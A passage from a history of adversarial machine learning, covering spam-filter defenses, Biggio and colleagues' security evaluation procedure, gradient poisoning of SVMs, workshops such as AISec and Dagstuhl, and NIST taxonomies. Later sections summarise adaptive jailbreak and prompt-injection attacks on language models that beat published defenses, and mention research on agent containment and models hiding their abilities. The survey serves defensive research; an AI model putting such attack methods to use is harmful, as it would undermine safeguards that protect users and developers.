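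Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems under attack*, tried to spread weight more evenly across features by combining classifiers. They used bagging and the random subspace method, which trains each classifier on a different random selection of features. A classifier trained without the word "Viagra" has to rely on other features to detect spam. Averaging the scores of many linear classifiers gives another linear classifier with the average of their weights, so a word that dominates some of them will have less influence on the result.

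According to Huang and colleagues, the combined spam filter was no more accurate than a single classifier in normal use but significantly more robust under attack. In a related 2010 paper, *Multiple Classifier Systems for Robust Classifier Design in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli wrote only that their results gave "some hints" that ensembles could be useful.

### Anticipating the disguise

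The defenses so far don't require a prediction of exactly what the attacker will do. The adversary-aware filter of Dalvi and colleagues does. It works out which messages a spammer would turn into the message it has received, and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x that the spammer would turn into x′

Suppose 5% of spam originally consists of an obvious message A, which the spammer would disguise as B. Only 0.1% of spam would look like B without this disguise. The filter now estimates that B makes up 5.1% of spam, so the odds it calculates that B is spam are 51 times as high.

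The same formula gives an undisguised A zero probability, because it is based on the assumption that no sensible spammer would send A unchanged. A careless spammer who does so could therefore get it delivered, although an ordinary filter would have caught it. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that, in general, the defense works against the best attack on the original filter but can do worse than that filter when the attacker does something else, including leaving the message unchanged.

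In Dalvi and colleagues' tests, the assumption also reduced false positives slightly, because the filter no longer blocked some legitimate messages that looked like undisguised spam. But the filter's designer still needs to know the spammer's costs and method.

### Attacks adapted to the defense

In 2011, Huang and colleagues still knew of "no proven defense against evasion". They considered randomization and misleading answers promising, but nobody had shown that randomizing a classifier increases the number of queries an attacker needs.

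Later researchers tried similar ideas on neural networks that classify images. Many of their defenses made gradients useless to the attacker, for example by adding randomness or a processing step that has no useful gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), examined nine defenses from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Against randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, much as a spammer can average a random filter's verdicts over many copies of a message. Where a step had no useful gradient, they substituted a similar step that had one.

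In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported the same pattern for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested twelve published defenses against jailbreaks, which get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and prompt injections, instructions planted in material the model reads. They adapted their attacks to each defense, using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

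The figures are strong evidence that the original tests were too easy. Most of those tests used fixed sets of known attacks, or attacks that took little account of the defense. The figures don't predict how often an ordinary attempt will work, because these attackers had far more computing power and patience than most users.

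## Reactive and proactive arms races, and testing classifiers by simulated attack

More than ten years before *The Attacker Moves Second*, the Cagliari group had worked out a systematic way to test classifiers with simulated attacks. It starts from a distinction between two kinds of arms race, which Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013), in *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack*, drew as cycles of four steps:

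| Step | Reactive cycle | Proactive cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker analyzes the system | The designer models an attacker |
| 2 | The attacker devises an attack | The designer simulates the attack |
| 3 | The designer analyzes the attack | The designer measures the damage |
| 4 | The designer develops a countermeasure, such as retraining or new features | The designer develops a countermeasure if the damage is serious |

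In the proactive cycle, the designer acts as both attacker and defender, and repeats the steps for each new version of the system before releasing it. Roli and colleagues expected this to slow the reactive race, because attackers would need more time, skill and resources to find the remaining flaws. They did not expect it to replace the reactive cycle, because a designer's model leaves out whatever is unknown about the attacker or changes later.

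### Image spam

The group's standard example of a reactive race was image spam. Around 2005, spammers began putting their sales pitch in an attached picture, which text-only filters could not read. The anti-spam company IronPort estimated that image spam grew from 1% of all spam in 2005 to 21% in July 2006, according to *Image spam grows to 20 percent of spam* (2006). The spammers' software varied the size, colors, background and fonts of each picture so that filters would treat every copy as a new message.

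Filter designers responded with signatures of known spam images and with optical character recognition (OCR), which extracts the text from a picture so that an ordinary filter can classify it. In response, spammers added random noise to the pictures, which interfered with both. Biggio and Roli point out that the noise looked like the distorted text that websites use to keep out spammers' programs. Designers then trained classifiers on visual features of the pictures themselves.

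Symantec's *The State of Spam* (2007) estimates that image spam peaked at nearly 52% of all spam in January 2007 and fell to 16% by May. Total spam held steady, and more of it linked to pictures stored on the web. Spammers tried PDF attachments in June and July. eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust* reports that these reached nearly 20% of spam and dropped below 1% by the end of August. Roli and colleagues consider it debatable why image spam declined. The countermeasures may have deterred spammers, or the pictures may have taken up too much time and bandwidth.

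Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, tested how well SpamAssassin's optical character recognition (OCR) plug-in could recognize disguised text. They took 1,779 image spam emails from their own inboxes and replaced the pictures with one that the plug-in always recognized. They then disguised this picture in three ways that spammers used, in ten steps of increasing strength, keeping the text readable for people. When the disguise was strongest, the plug-in recognized none of the pictures with randomly colored text and backgrounds, and none of those with lines cut through the letters. It still recognized about 66% of the pictures with misaligned letters on a background of random shapes.

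The complete filter did much better, because the plug-in is only one of SpamAssassin's many tests. With its text classifier and internet-based checks switched on, it still caught 75% to 90% of the messages even when the attack was at full strength. On the original pictures, it caught over 80% without the plug-in and only 6% more with it.

### The evaluation procedure

Designers usually test a classifier on data they have set aside, which tells them little once an attacker breaks stationarity. In 2014 Biggio and colleagues published a general procedure for testing classifiers on the data they would meet under attack. It drew together many earlier studies, most of which had simulated one attack on one application. The procedure has four steps:

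1. Define the attack scenario. The designer states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and works out the best attack for such an attacker.
2. Describe the data under attack. The designer decides how common each class will be, what share of each class the attacker manipulates, and what the manipulated examples look like.
3. Generate training and test sets that fit this description. If the attack leaves the training data alone, the original training set stays as it is.
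4. Train and test the classifier in the usual way, and repeat this for attacks of increasing strength.

The second step treats each class y as a mixture of manipulated and ordinary examples:

p(x | y) = p(x | y, attacked) · P(attacked | y) + p(x | y, not attacked) · P(not attacked | y)

Suppose a designer wants a test set of 10,000 messages, of which 60% are spam, and expects half of all spam to be disguised. For each message, a program draws the class, then, for spam, whether it is disguised, and picks a message from the matching pile. The result is about 4,000 legitimate messages, 3,000 ordinary spams and 3,000 disguised ones. The designer needs a way to produce examples of disguised spam, but doesn't need a formula for it.

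A security evaluation curve, as Biggio and Roli call it, plots a classifier's performance against attack strength. The strength might be the number of words a spammer changes or the share of the training data an attacker controls. At zero strength, the curve shows the result of an ordinary test. The curves of two classifiers can cross, so the one that does better in an ordinary test may do worse under attack.

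### Spam, fingerprints and intrusions

Biggio and colleagues first used the procedure to choose among eight spam filters. The filters were two linear classifiers, a support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression, each tried with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words as features. They were trained on 10,000 messages from a public collection and tested on the next 10,000 to arrive. The simulated spammer knew every weight and could add or disguise up to a fixed number of words in each spam message, starting with the words that had the largest weights. The researchers scored each filter by how much spam it caught at settings that blocked up to 10% of legitimate mail.

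Without an attack, all eight filters performed about equally well, so an ordinary test gave no reason to prefer any of them. Logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly did best at every attack strength, but it was still not secure against this spammer, who could get all the spam through by changing 30 to 50 words, depending on the filter.

They also tested a common belief about systems that check both a face and a fingerprint, namely that an impostor would have to fake both. They used recorded scores for 517 people, which show how closely each face or fingerprint matched a stored one. The system accepts a person if

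p(s | genuine) / p(s | impostor) ≥ t

where s is the pair of scores and t is a threshold. At a threshold that accepted 90% of genuine users, the system wrongly accepted 0.1% of impostors who faked nothing. To simulate a fake, the researchers replaced one of the impostor's scores with a score from the genuine user. A fake face raised the rate of wrong acceptances to about 10%, and a fake fingerprint raised it to about 70%.

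The system had learned only from impostors who used their own faces and fingers. Presumably a close fingerprint match was so rare among them that it outweighed a poor face match. The simulation assumes a perfect fake, an assumption that Biggio and colleagues acknowledged may be too pessimistic.

An intrusion detector gave the clearest case of a classifier that was best without an attack and not under one. The detector learns from normal network packets, using the frequency of each byte value as features, and raises an alarm when a packet is too unlike them. It measures similarity with the function

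K(x, z) = e^(−γ‖x − z‖²)

The designer has to choose γ, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Two packets a distance of 2 apart have a similarity of 0.14 if γ is 0.5 and 0.96 if γ is 0.01.

The simulated attacker added packets with the same byte frequencies as the intrusions planned for later to the training data. Shuffling the bytes of an intrusion produces such a packet, which does no harm that might reveal it. The detector trained on 20,000 normal packets plus the attacker's, and the test set contained 20,000 normal packets from the following day and 205 intrusions.

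The detector with γ = 0.5 did slightly better than the one with γ = 0.01 when the training data was clean, but worse once the attacker supplied about 1% of the data, or roughly 200 packets. The performance of the detector with γ = 0.01 hardly changed until the attacker's share passed 30%. A large γ makes the detector accept a small region around each training packet, so every poisoned packet lets the matching intrusion through. With a small γ, the many normal packets largely determine what the detector accepts. Biggio and colleagues recommended the smaller value unless the designer could rule out an attacker who controls more than 1% of the training data.

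The procedure can also reveal flaws before anyone has exploited them. Roli and colleagues applied it to a face recognition system that compares each visitor with the average of five stored images of the person they claim to be. When a new image matches closely enough, it replaces one of the stored ones. An attacker can therefore shift the average toward their own face by presenting a series of printed faces, much as an intruder can shift the sphere detector. In a simulation with one attacker and one victim, the shift took about 14 fake images. After half of them, the attacker had a good chance of getting in with their own face, and the system increasingly rejected the victim.

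### Poisoning by gradient ascent

In the intrusion example, the researchers chose the poisoned packets by reasoning about what would help an intruder. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), had a program search for the most damaging training example instead. The search tries to maximize the classifier's loss on a separate validation set:

L(x_c) = Σ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ)), over all validation examples k

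Here x_c is the poisoned example, f is the SVM trained on the original data plus x_c, and yₖ is +1 or −1 depending on the true class. The loss for an example is zero if the SVM classifies it correctly by a comfortable margin. The method works as follows:

1. Copy an example from one class and give it the label of the other.
2. Train the SVM with this example included.
3. Calculate in which direction a small change to the example would raise L fastest. This direction is the gradient.
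4. Move the example a small step in that direction and update the SVM.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until L hardly rises.

The third step is difficult because moving the poisoned example affects the loss by changing what the SVM learns, and retraining for every possible move would take far too long. But an SVM's decision boundary depends only on its support vectors, the training examples that lie close to the boundary or on its wrong side. The steps therefore have to be small enough not to change which examples are support vectors. The boundary then shifts smoothly, and the attacker can calculate the shift from the equations that the trained SVM satisfies. The search may also stop at a point that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall.

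Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. A single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabeling an image without altering it raised the error rate much less. For 7 and 1, the search started from a 7 labeled as a 1 and gradually straightened its lower part, so the final image looked somewhat like both digits.

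These figures come from example runs. In repeated runs with other training images, the error rose steadily with the share of poisoned data but varied a great deal, unsurprisingly given so little training data. The attacker also knew the training set and chose the label. Biggio and colleagues suggested that a real attacker could use similar data in place of the actual training set, but they called the need to control labels an important practical limitation. Digits are also an easy case because the features are pixels, so the attacker can turn the calculated features directly into an image.

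### When a reactive defense is enough

A proactive designer may spend effort on attacks that never happen. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, asked when a defender who only responds to past attacks can do as well as one who plans ahead. In their model, an attacker moves through a network step by step, for example from a web server to a database, and earns a reward for each machine reached. The defender divides a fixed budget among the possible steps. An attack a costs the attacker

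cost(a) = Σ d(e) / w(e), over all steps e in the attack

where d(e) is what the defender spends on step e, and w(e) measures how hard that step is to defend. The attacker's return is the total reward divided by the total cost.

In each round, the defender divides the budget and the attacker, who knows the division, chooses an attack. The defender then learns which steps the attacker used, but not what they were worth. The reactive defender gives every step seen so far a share of the budget proportional to

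β^(−n(e)/w(e))

Here n(e) is the number of attacks that have used the step, and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.9 and two steps are equally easy to defend, with w = 1, a step that has been used in ten more attacks than the other gets about 2.9 times as much. If β is very small, the defender overreacts to the latest attack, so the method sets β close to 1 as the rounds go on.

Barth and colleagues proved that, over enough rounds, the attacker's return against this defender is at most 1 + α times the return against the best fixed division of the budget. This holds for any α above zero, even if the fixed planner knew the whole network from the start. The proof uses the same theory as prediction with expert advice. A sufficient number of rounds is

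T ≥ [(13/√2)(1 + 1/α)W]² ln E

where E is the number of steps in the network and W is the sum of w(e) over the steps that an attacker can take first. Suppose the attacker can reach any of ten machines directly, and w is 1 for each. The formula guarantees that the attacker earns at most twice the planner's figure after about 78,000 attacks, and at most 10% more after about 2.4 million. A large mail service may see that many spam messages in a short time, but few organizations will experience, or survive, that many break-ins.

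The reactive defender can do well much sooner. If only one of the ten machines is worth attacking and the attacker always targets it, the defender moves the whole budget there after the first attack. A planner who doesn't know which machine is valuable has to defend all ten equally, which gives the attacker ten times the return that a fully informed planner would allow.

The result depends on three conditions: no single attack is catastrophic, the defender can move the budget without loss, and the defender observes the attacks. Ordinary spam meets them fairly well, since each missed message does little harm and its recipient usually notices it. The focused attack on a contract bid fails the first and third, because losing one bid may be very costly and the victim may never find out. The guarantee still holds if an attacker mixes in decoy attacks to mislead the defender, but not if the attacks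 go unrecognized, as when a spammer's harmless-looking advice enters the training data.

### The limits of simulated attacks, and language models

A classifier can also pass a test because the simulated attack was weak. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector for malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the files past it. They suspected that the detector was robust because its decision rule was nonlinear. According to Biggio and Roli, however, the attack was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio and others evaded nonlinear classifiers by following the gradient, and Šrndić and Laskov later used this method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a similar pattern in later research, where most proposed defenses soon turned out to rest on incorrect or incomplete tests.

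For language models, every step of the Cagliari procedure is harder to carry out. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, explain several reasons:

- "Harmful" text has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless.
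- An attacker can send any text at all. Researchers can limit how far an attack changes an image's pixels, but a jailbreak has no comparable measure of strength to plot a curve against.
- Text consists of separate symbols, so an attacker can't improve it by tiny steps along a gradient. In early 2025, people still found stronger attacks than programs did.
- A model that refuses every request passes a safety test but is useless, and usefulness is itself hard to measure.
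- Companies update their models without notice, so other researchers often can't repeat a test.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may fail less often in typical attacks, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case. They also discuss the opposing view that the problems only look harder because researchers have moved from artificial problems to real ones. They advise keeping the two aims apart and using narrow, well-defined problems to measure scientific progress.

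Automated attacks have improved since then. On a selection of tests in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human testers together succeeded every time. By July 2026, a model trained to attack other models had substantially outperformed human testers on a set of prompt injections, according to *GPT-Red*. The paper adds that people may still find kinds of attack that the model has not found.

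Tests that use fixed attacks are still misleading. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a fixed prompt injection attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defense, so it can't show whether adding a defense helps. *AutoDojo* also generates new injections for each defense, and these succeeded at least some of the time against most defenses that stopped the fixed attack. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defenses that had done well against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. That difference probably overstates the effect of adapting, because the fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen because the model was vulnerable in them.

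Developers can nevertheless use the proactive cycle to make a model harder to attack. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes a set of training tasks that teach a model which of several conflicting instructions to follow. After training GPT-5 Mini on them, the researchers paid 127 people to attack it, letting them refine their attempts after each failure. The attack success rate fell from 36.2% to 11.7%, and to 7.1% when a separate program also checked the model's output. However, the attackers worked on the same types of task as those in the training set, so the model may be less robust to other kinds of attack.

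## Workshops and seminars, 2007 to 2012

The attacks and defenses that the Berkeley group classified together had first been presented to different audiences. Dalvi and colleagues presented their game between filter and spammer at a data mining conference, for example, while Newsome and colleagues presented Polygraph at a security symposium. Workshops in 2003 and 2004 had covered data mining for computer security. In 2006 Chan and Lippmann edited a special topic on the subject for the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, choosing four of nineteen submissions. All four papers were about using learning to analyze spam, malicious programs or encrypted traffic.

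### The NIPS workshop of December 2007

Richard Lippmann of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory then organized a workshop at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, with Pavel Laskov, who worked at the University of Tübingen and a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany. In the announcement, *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*, they called security a difficult area because adversaries manipulate training data and vary their attacks to defeat new systems. They wanted to find out whether different security applications had problems, solutions and theory in common, and to "determine if machine learning can indeed work well in adversarial environments". They also hoped to get security and machine learning researchers talking to each other. The papers included *Learning To Predict Bad Behavior* (2008) by Ahmed, Feamster and Gray.

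The workshop evidently didn't settle whether learning could work. A month later, Laskov (2008) wrote in *CfP*, a call for papers for a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, that nobody yet understood well how learning systems behave in adversarial environments. Earlier researchers had mostly found attacks on particular applications or designed algorithms that were robust in particular situations. Laskov and Lippmann asked for more general answers about how an adversary can influence each stage of learning, how much effort an attack takes, and how much accuracy an algorithm loses by being robust.

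The call mentions "evasion or subversion goals" but not causative or exploratory attacks, so the Berkeley terms were not yet common property.

### The special issue of 2010

Authors had until March 2008 to submit, but the issue did not appear until 2010. It contained four papers:

- Barreno, Nelson and colleagues presented the revised Berkeley taxonomy and tried it out on SpamBayes.
- Dekel, Shamir and Xiao designed classifiers that still work when an adversary deletes or corrupts some features, a problem that Globerson and Roweis had studied in 2006.
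- Song and colleagues showed that modern tools for rewriting malicious code could get it past current intrusion detectors and antivirus programs.
- Abernethy, Chapelle and Castillo worked on detecting web spam, pages that someone has built to manipulate search engine rankings.

The 2006 version of the taxonomy had appeared at a security symposium, so the issue brought it to a journal that machine learning researchers read. Laskov and Lippmann presented it there as a standard taxonomy of the attacks to expect. Calling it standard was a little premature, since the Berkeley researchers revised it again the next year.

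Some of the best research on how much effort an attack takes appeared outside the workshops and seminars. At a 2010 conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, Kloft and Laskov presented work on poisoning an anomaly detector, and Nelson and colleagues presented work on evading classifiers with few queries.

### AISec and the name of the field

In October 2008 Dirk Balfanz and Jessica Staddon chaired the first ACM Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence (AISec), held alongside a large computer security conference in Alexandria, Virginia. dblp's *1st AISecCCS 2008* (2008) lists nine papers and two keynotes. Most of the papers were about using artificial intelligence for security. Their subjects included captchas (tests that distinguish people from programs), flooding attacks, worms and malware.

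The clearest exception was *Open problems in the security of learning*, a position paper by the Berkeley group and several colleagues. Christopher Clifton's keynote on private and secure machine learning also dealt with the security of learning itself. Kloft, Laskov and others presented a method for choosing an anomaly detector's features.

At the 2010 workshop, J. D. Tygar, one of the Berkeley researchers, gave an invited talk called "Adversarial Machine Learning" about the group's work. Huang and colleagues expanded the talk into a paper of the same name, which they presented at AISec in Chicago in October 2011. They defined the field as "the study of effective machine learning techniques against an adversarial opponent". To explain why the field was needed, they compared security to chess, in which a player has to anticipate how the opponent will respond to a strategy.

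Laskov and Lippmann had already written of "adversarial machine learning problems" in their 2007 announcement. The 2011 paper brought together a definition, a taxonomy, two detailed case studies and a discussion of privacy under the name "adversarial machine learning", which researchers still use for the whole field.

Researchers were also moving between groups. Blaine Nelson, who had worked on the SpamBayes attacks at Berkeley, later worked with Laskov at Tübingen. In 2012 they and Battista Biggio of Cagliari published the gradient attack on support vector machines. Researchers who changed jobs or wrote papers together would also have spread a common vocabulary, so it is hard to say how much the meetings contributed.

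### Doubts about learning in security

Many security specialists had the more basic objection that learning didn't work well enough even when nobody attacked it. In *Computer Security and Machine Learning* (2011), Konrad Rieck, then at the Technical University of Berlin, acknowledged that few projects had produced practical results and that there was "notable skepticism" among security researchers. He partly blamed researchers who had used security problems only to compare learning methods.

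Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, the best-known skeptics, argued in 2010 that finding attacks on a network is fundamentally different from the tasks where machine learning usually succeeds. According to Rieck, they suggested using learning only to preprocess data.

False alarms are one reason the problem is hard. Suppose a network handles a million connections a day, of which 100 are attacks. A detector that catches all 100 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless connections will raise about 1,100 alarms, about 1,000 of them false. A spam filter with the same error rates would do very well, because about half of the mail it checks may be spam.

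Rieck extended Sommer and Paxson's analysis from intrusion detection to security in general, and named five things that a learning system needs:

1. Effectiveness. It must detect, analyze or prevent threats, with few enough false alarms.
2. Efficiency. It must be fast enough to improve on conventional methods.
3. Transparency. Operators won't run a system that can't explain its decisions.
4. Controllability. An operator must be able to correct a wrong decision immediately.
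5. Robustness. Attackers will try to mislead the system or evade it.

Most earlier research had dealt only with the first two of the five requirements. Rieck thought that neglect of the other three largely explained why so few organizations used machine learning, but added that many conventional security tools don't meet all five either.

Rieck disagreed with Sommer and Paxson about the remedy, arguing that learning can protect against new threats only if it is part of the first line of defense. Using it just to prepare data would give up its main advantage. Rieck proposed keeping learning in the first line of defense under human supervision. For example, a program could translate a learned model into patterns and rules that an operator could read and edit. Honeypots, decoy machines that attract attacks, could supply fresh training examples.

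This addresses the complaint about opaque systems better than the problem of hostile data. An attacker who recognizes a honeypot can choose what it records, much as the allergy attack on Autograph supplied the traffic that system learned from. Rieck also wrote that designers could make learning withstand different types of attack, for instance by randomizing or diversifying it. That was optimistic, since in the same year Huang and colleagues knew of no proven defense against evasion. Rieck's talk at an October 2023 seminar on AI in security was listed in the schedule as "The Bumpy Road of AI-based Attack Detection" (Dagstuhl, 2023).

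### The Dagstuhl workshop of 2012

From 9 to 14 September 2012, researchers in machine learning and computer security met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science conference center in Germany. The organizers came from the three groups that had done the most to develop the early frameworks: Anthony Joseph and Tygar from Berkeley, Laskov from Tübingen and Fabio Roli from Cagliari. Nelson coordinated the meeting.

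Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2012) lists 29 participants, including Lippmann, Rieck, Biggio and Daniel Lowd, whose work with Meek had introduced query counts. A few participants came from companies such as Google and Microsoft, and one came from Germany's federal office for information security.

The workshop had 22 invited talks, on subjects that included game theory, privacy, data sanitization and ways to measure security. Some speakers went well beyond filters and detectors and discussed hostile advertisements, identifying the author of a text, and the use of learning for attacks. Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013) list the subjects in a report with the same title as the workshop.

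The participants also split into three working groups. One discussed how security practitioners were using machine learning, another discussed how to make learning secure, and the third discussed where else secure learning might be useful.

The skeptics' concerns came up throughout the week. Participants spoke of general uneasiness about machine learning and reluctance to use it in security. They recommended using methods that are easier to interpret and trust, and having human operators guide the learning process, interpret its results and prevent unintended consequences. These recommendations closely resemble Rieck's points about transparency and control.

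On the technical side, they recommended that researchers build the adversary into the learning problem, using game theory to obtain guarantees. They also recommended that researchers define what it means for a learner to be secure and agree on benchmarks for measuring its security.

The organizers then published a 30-page manifesto, again under the workshop's title, in which Joseph and colleagues called for more research on the established applications, such as detecting attacks and analyzing malicious software. For secure learning itself, they most emphasized new formal approaches with provable guarantees, since few existing techniques had any. They also named applications outside computer security where people might attack a learner: social media spam, plagiarism detection, authorship identification, copyright enforcement, sentiment analysis and computer vision, particularly for biometrics.

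### The priorities ten years later

Laskov, Biggio and Rieck returned to Dagstuhl in July 2022 to run a seminar with Nicholas Carlini of Google. In the seminar report, *Security of Machine Learning*, Biggio, Carlini and colleagues wrote that there was still "no comprehensive theory and design methodology" for the field. Most defenses relied on heuristics and had no formal guarantees. Certified defenses existed, including the 2017 certificates for poisoned data, but those certificates had given no useful guarantee for the Enron e-mail. The problem set out in the manifesto was the right one, but solving it proved much harder than finding new attacks.

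Transparency also remained an open problem. Researchers had developed many ways to explain a model's decisions, but Biggio and colleagues didn't know how to use the explanations to judge whether a model was secure.

Researchers did get common benchmarks, but these caused other problems. Giovanni Apruzzese told the 2022 seminar that reviewers are so used to the standard data sets that they rarely question them, even when the data has known flaws, and are harder on papers that use anything else. Fabio Pierazzi described a flaw in how researchers usually test malware detectors. They split the data at random, so a detector may train on programs newer than those in its test. When Pierazzi and colleagues trained only on older programs and tested on newer ones, the performance of even leading detectors fell quickly over time.

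The 2012 participants had also wanted to know more about practice. Kathrin Grosse reported on interviews with 15 people who worked with machine learning in industry. A third were worried about attacks on it, but companies often gave such attacks less attention than access control or cryptography. Grosse's studies found real cases of both poisoning and evasion, though neither seemed frequent. Two papers that Dagstuhl's *Security of Machine Learning* (2022) lists among the seminar's results, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, suggest that the question of real attacks was unsettled.

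The manifesto was least accurate about which applications researchers would focus on. It mentioned computer vision near the end of a list of other applications, but after 2014 images became the field's main test case. By 2022 the seminar's organizers were asking in which other domains attacks would occur.

The list did not include language models. In November 2025 Laskov helped organize another Dagstuhl seminar, on their security. In *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues concluded that the methods developed for conventional machine learning were insufficient for them. Giovanni Cherubin of Microsoft Research told the seminar that work on the security of older models had benefited from decades of learning theory, and that a similar understanding of language models seemed out of reach for the foreseeable future. If so, the provable guarantees that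 the manifesto called for are even further off for language models. Older problems also persisted, and Apruzzese pointed out that research on detecting phishing e-mail still relied too heavily on data sets containing messages up to 20 years old.

### AISec in 2026

AISec grew from nine papers in 2008 to 39 at its latest meeting, in The Hague on 15 November 2026 (AISec, *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security*, 2026). The balance of subjects also shifted. In 2026, 24 papers were about the security and privacy of AI itself, and 15 were about using AI for security and privacy.

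The call for papers still lists spam, intrusion detection, robust statistics, and differential privacy. "Adversarial ML" comes first among the theoretical topics. A newer heading, AI safety and trustworthiness, includes oversight of AI systems, containment of autonomous agents, and models that deliberately hide their abilities.

*Hacking Back the AI Hacker*, which proposes prompt injection as a defense against attackers who use language models, won one of the two best-paper prizes. A runner-up, *Trojan Hippo Bench*, is a benchmark for attacks on the stored memory of AI agents. David Wagner of Berkeley, a co-author, had described mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors with Soto in 2002.

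## How later taxonomies and standards reused the terms

Researchers now seldom use the terms "causative" and "exploratory" for attacks, but most still draw roughly the same distinction. The vocabulary was already changing in the 2012 paper on poisoning support vector machines. Biggio and colleagues cited the 2010 Berkeley article for the distinction, then defined poisoning as a causative attack that injects specially crafted points into the training data.

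### From "causative" to "poisoning"

Taken literally, that definition excludes the chaff attack on the Abilene traffic detector, which changes existing readings and adds no new ones. Yet Biggio and colleagues listed that attack among earlier studies of poisoning, so they were already using the word more loosely than they defined it. They also wrote that researchers had studied poisoning "only for simple anomaly detection methods". This leaves out the attacks on SpamBayes, although Nelson had worked on those too.

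Huang and colleagues used both "poisoning" and "evasion" in 2011, alongside the older terms "causative" and "exploratory". A few years later, Biggio and Roli wrote that causative and exploratory attacks were "more commonly known as" poisoning and evasion. The newer terms probably became more common because they describe what the attacker does. An engineer who has never read the Berkeley papers can guess what poisoned data is, but would need "causative attack" explained.

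The new terms differ slightly in scope from the old ones. Someone who probes a hospital's model to learn about its patients is carrying out an exploratory attack under the 2011 definition, but isn't evading anything. Later schemes therefore put such attacks under another heading, usually "privacy" or "oracle". "Poisoning" has broadened to include model poisoning, in which the attacker changes a model's parameters directly, for example by tampering with a model that other people will download.

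In 2016 Papernot and colleagues still used "exploratory", but inconsistently. In their introduction, they distinguish exploratory attacks, which produce outputs the attacker wants, from oracle attacks, which copy the model. In their threat model, they use "exploratory" for all attacks on a trained model, including those that only collect information about it. The Berkeley definitions had shifted between the same two meanings.

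### Training time and test time

Later taxonomies and standards all kept the division between training and use, though the wording changed. However, classifying attacks by when they happen is slightly different from classifying them by what they influence, as the first Berkeley axis did.

In the draft NIST report *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) listed two kinds of attack on training, poisoning and data access. An attacker with data access might use the training data to build a copy of the model. This doesn't change what the original model learns, so in the Berkeley scheme the attacker has no causative influence.

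Biggio and Roli kept the word "influence" but changed its definition. They define a causative attacker as one who can manipulate both training and test data, and an exploratory attacker as one who can manipulate only test data. These definitions leave out attackers who can manipulate only the training data, as in the focused attack on SpamBayes.

NIST withdrew the 2019 draft in March 2023 and started a new series, AI 100-2. The latest final edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), has the same main title as the 2011 Berkeley paper. The table compares this edition with the earlier schemes.

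| Scheme | When or how the attacker acts | What the attack violates | Other divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, 2006 to 2011 | Causative, exploratory | Integrity, availability; privacy from 2011 | Targeted to indiscriminate |
| Papernot and colleagues | Training, inference | Confidentiality (including privacy), integrity, availability | White-box, black-box |
| Biggio and Roli | Causative (poisoning), exploratory (evasion) | Integrity, availability, privacy | Attack specificity, error specificity, knowledge, limits on changing data |
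| Tabassi and colleagues | Training, testing | Integrity, availability, confidentiality, all treated as consequences | Target of the attack, knowledge, defenses |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Stage of the system's life cycle | Availability, integrity, privacy; misuse for generative systems | Type of system, capabilities, knowledge |

Unusually, the 2019 draft separated an attack's consequences from the attacker's intentions. Tabassi and colleagues reasoned that the consequences also depend on the defenses, and may not be what the attacker wanted. For example, if the owner marks the watch seller's harmless advice as spam, the attack backfires, and the filter also becomes more likely to block legitimate messages that use the same words. The seller intended an integrity attack, but the result is more false positives. The 2025 report went back to classifying attacks by what the attacker is trying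 to violate.

### The current NIST report

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by five things:

1. the type of AI system
2. the stage of the life cycle at which the attack takes place
3. the attacker's goals, expressed as the properties of the system they want to violate
4. the attacker's capabilities and access
5. the attacker's knowledge of the learning process and of anything else relevant

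The report has separate taxonomies for predictive and generative systems, a distinction the early schemes did not make. Predictive systems, such as spam filters and image classifiers, assign inputs to classes or estimate values. Generative systems, such as language models, produce new text, images or other content.

For predictive systems, the taxonomy has three attacker goals. An availability attack disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. An integrity attack makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce the output the attacker wants. A privacy attack makes the system leak restricted information, which may be about the training data or the model. The main methods are evasion, poisoning and several kinds of privacy attack.

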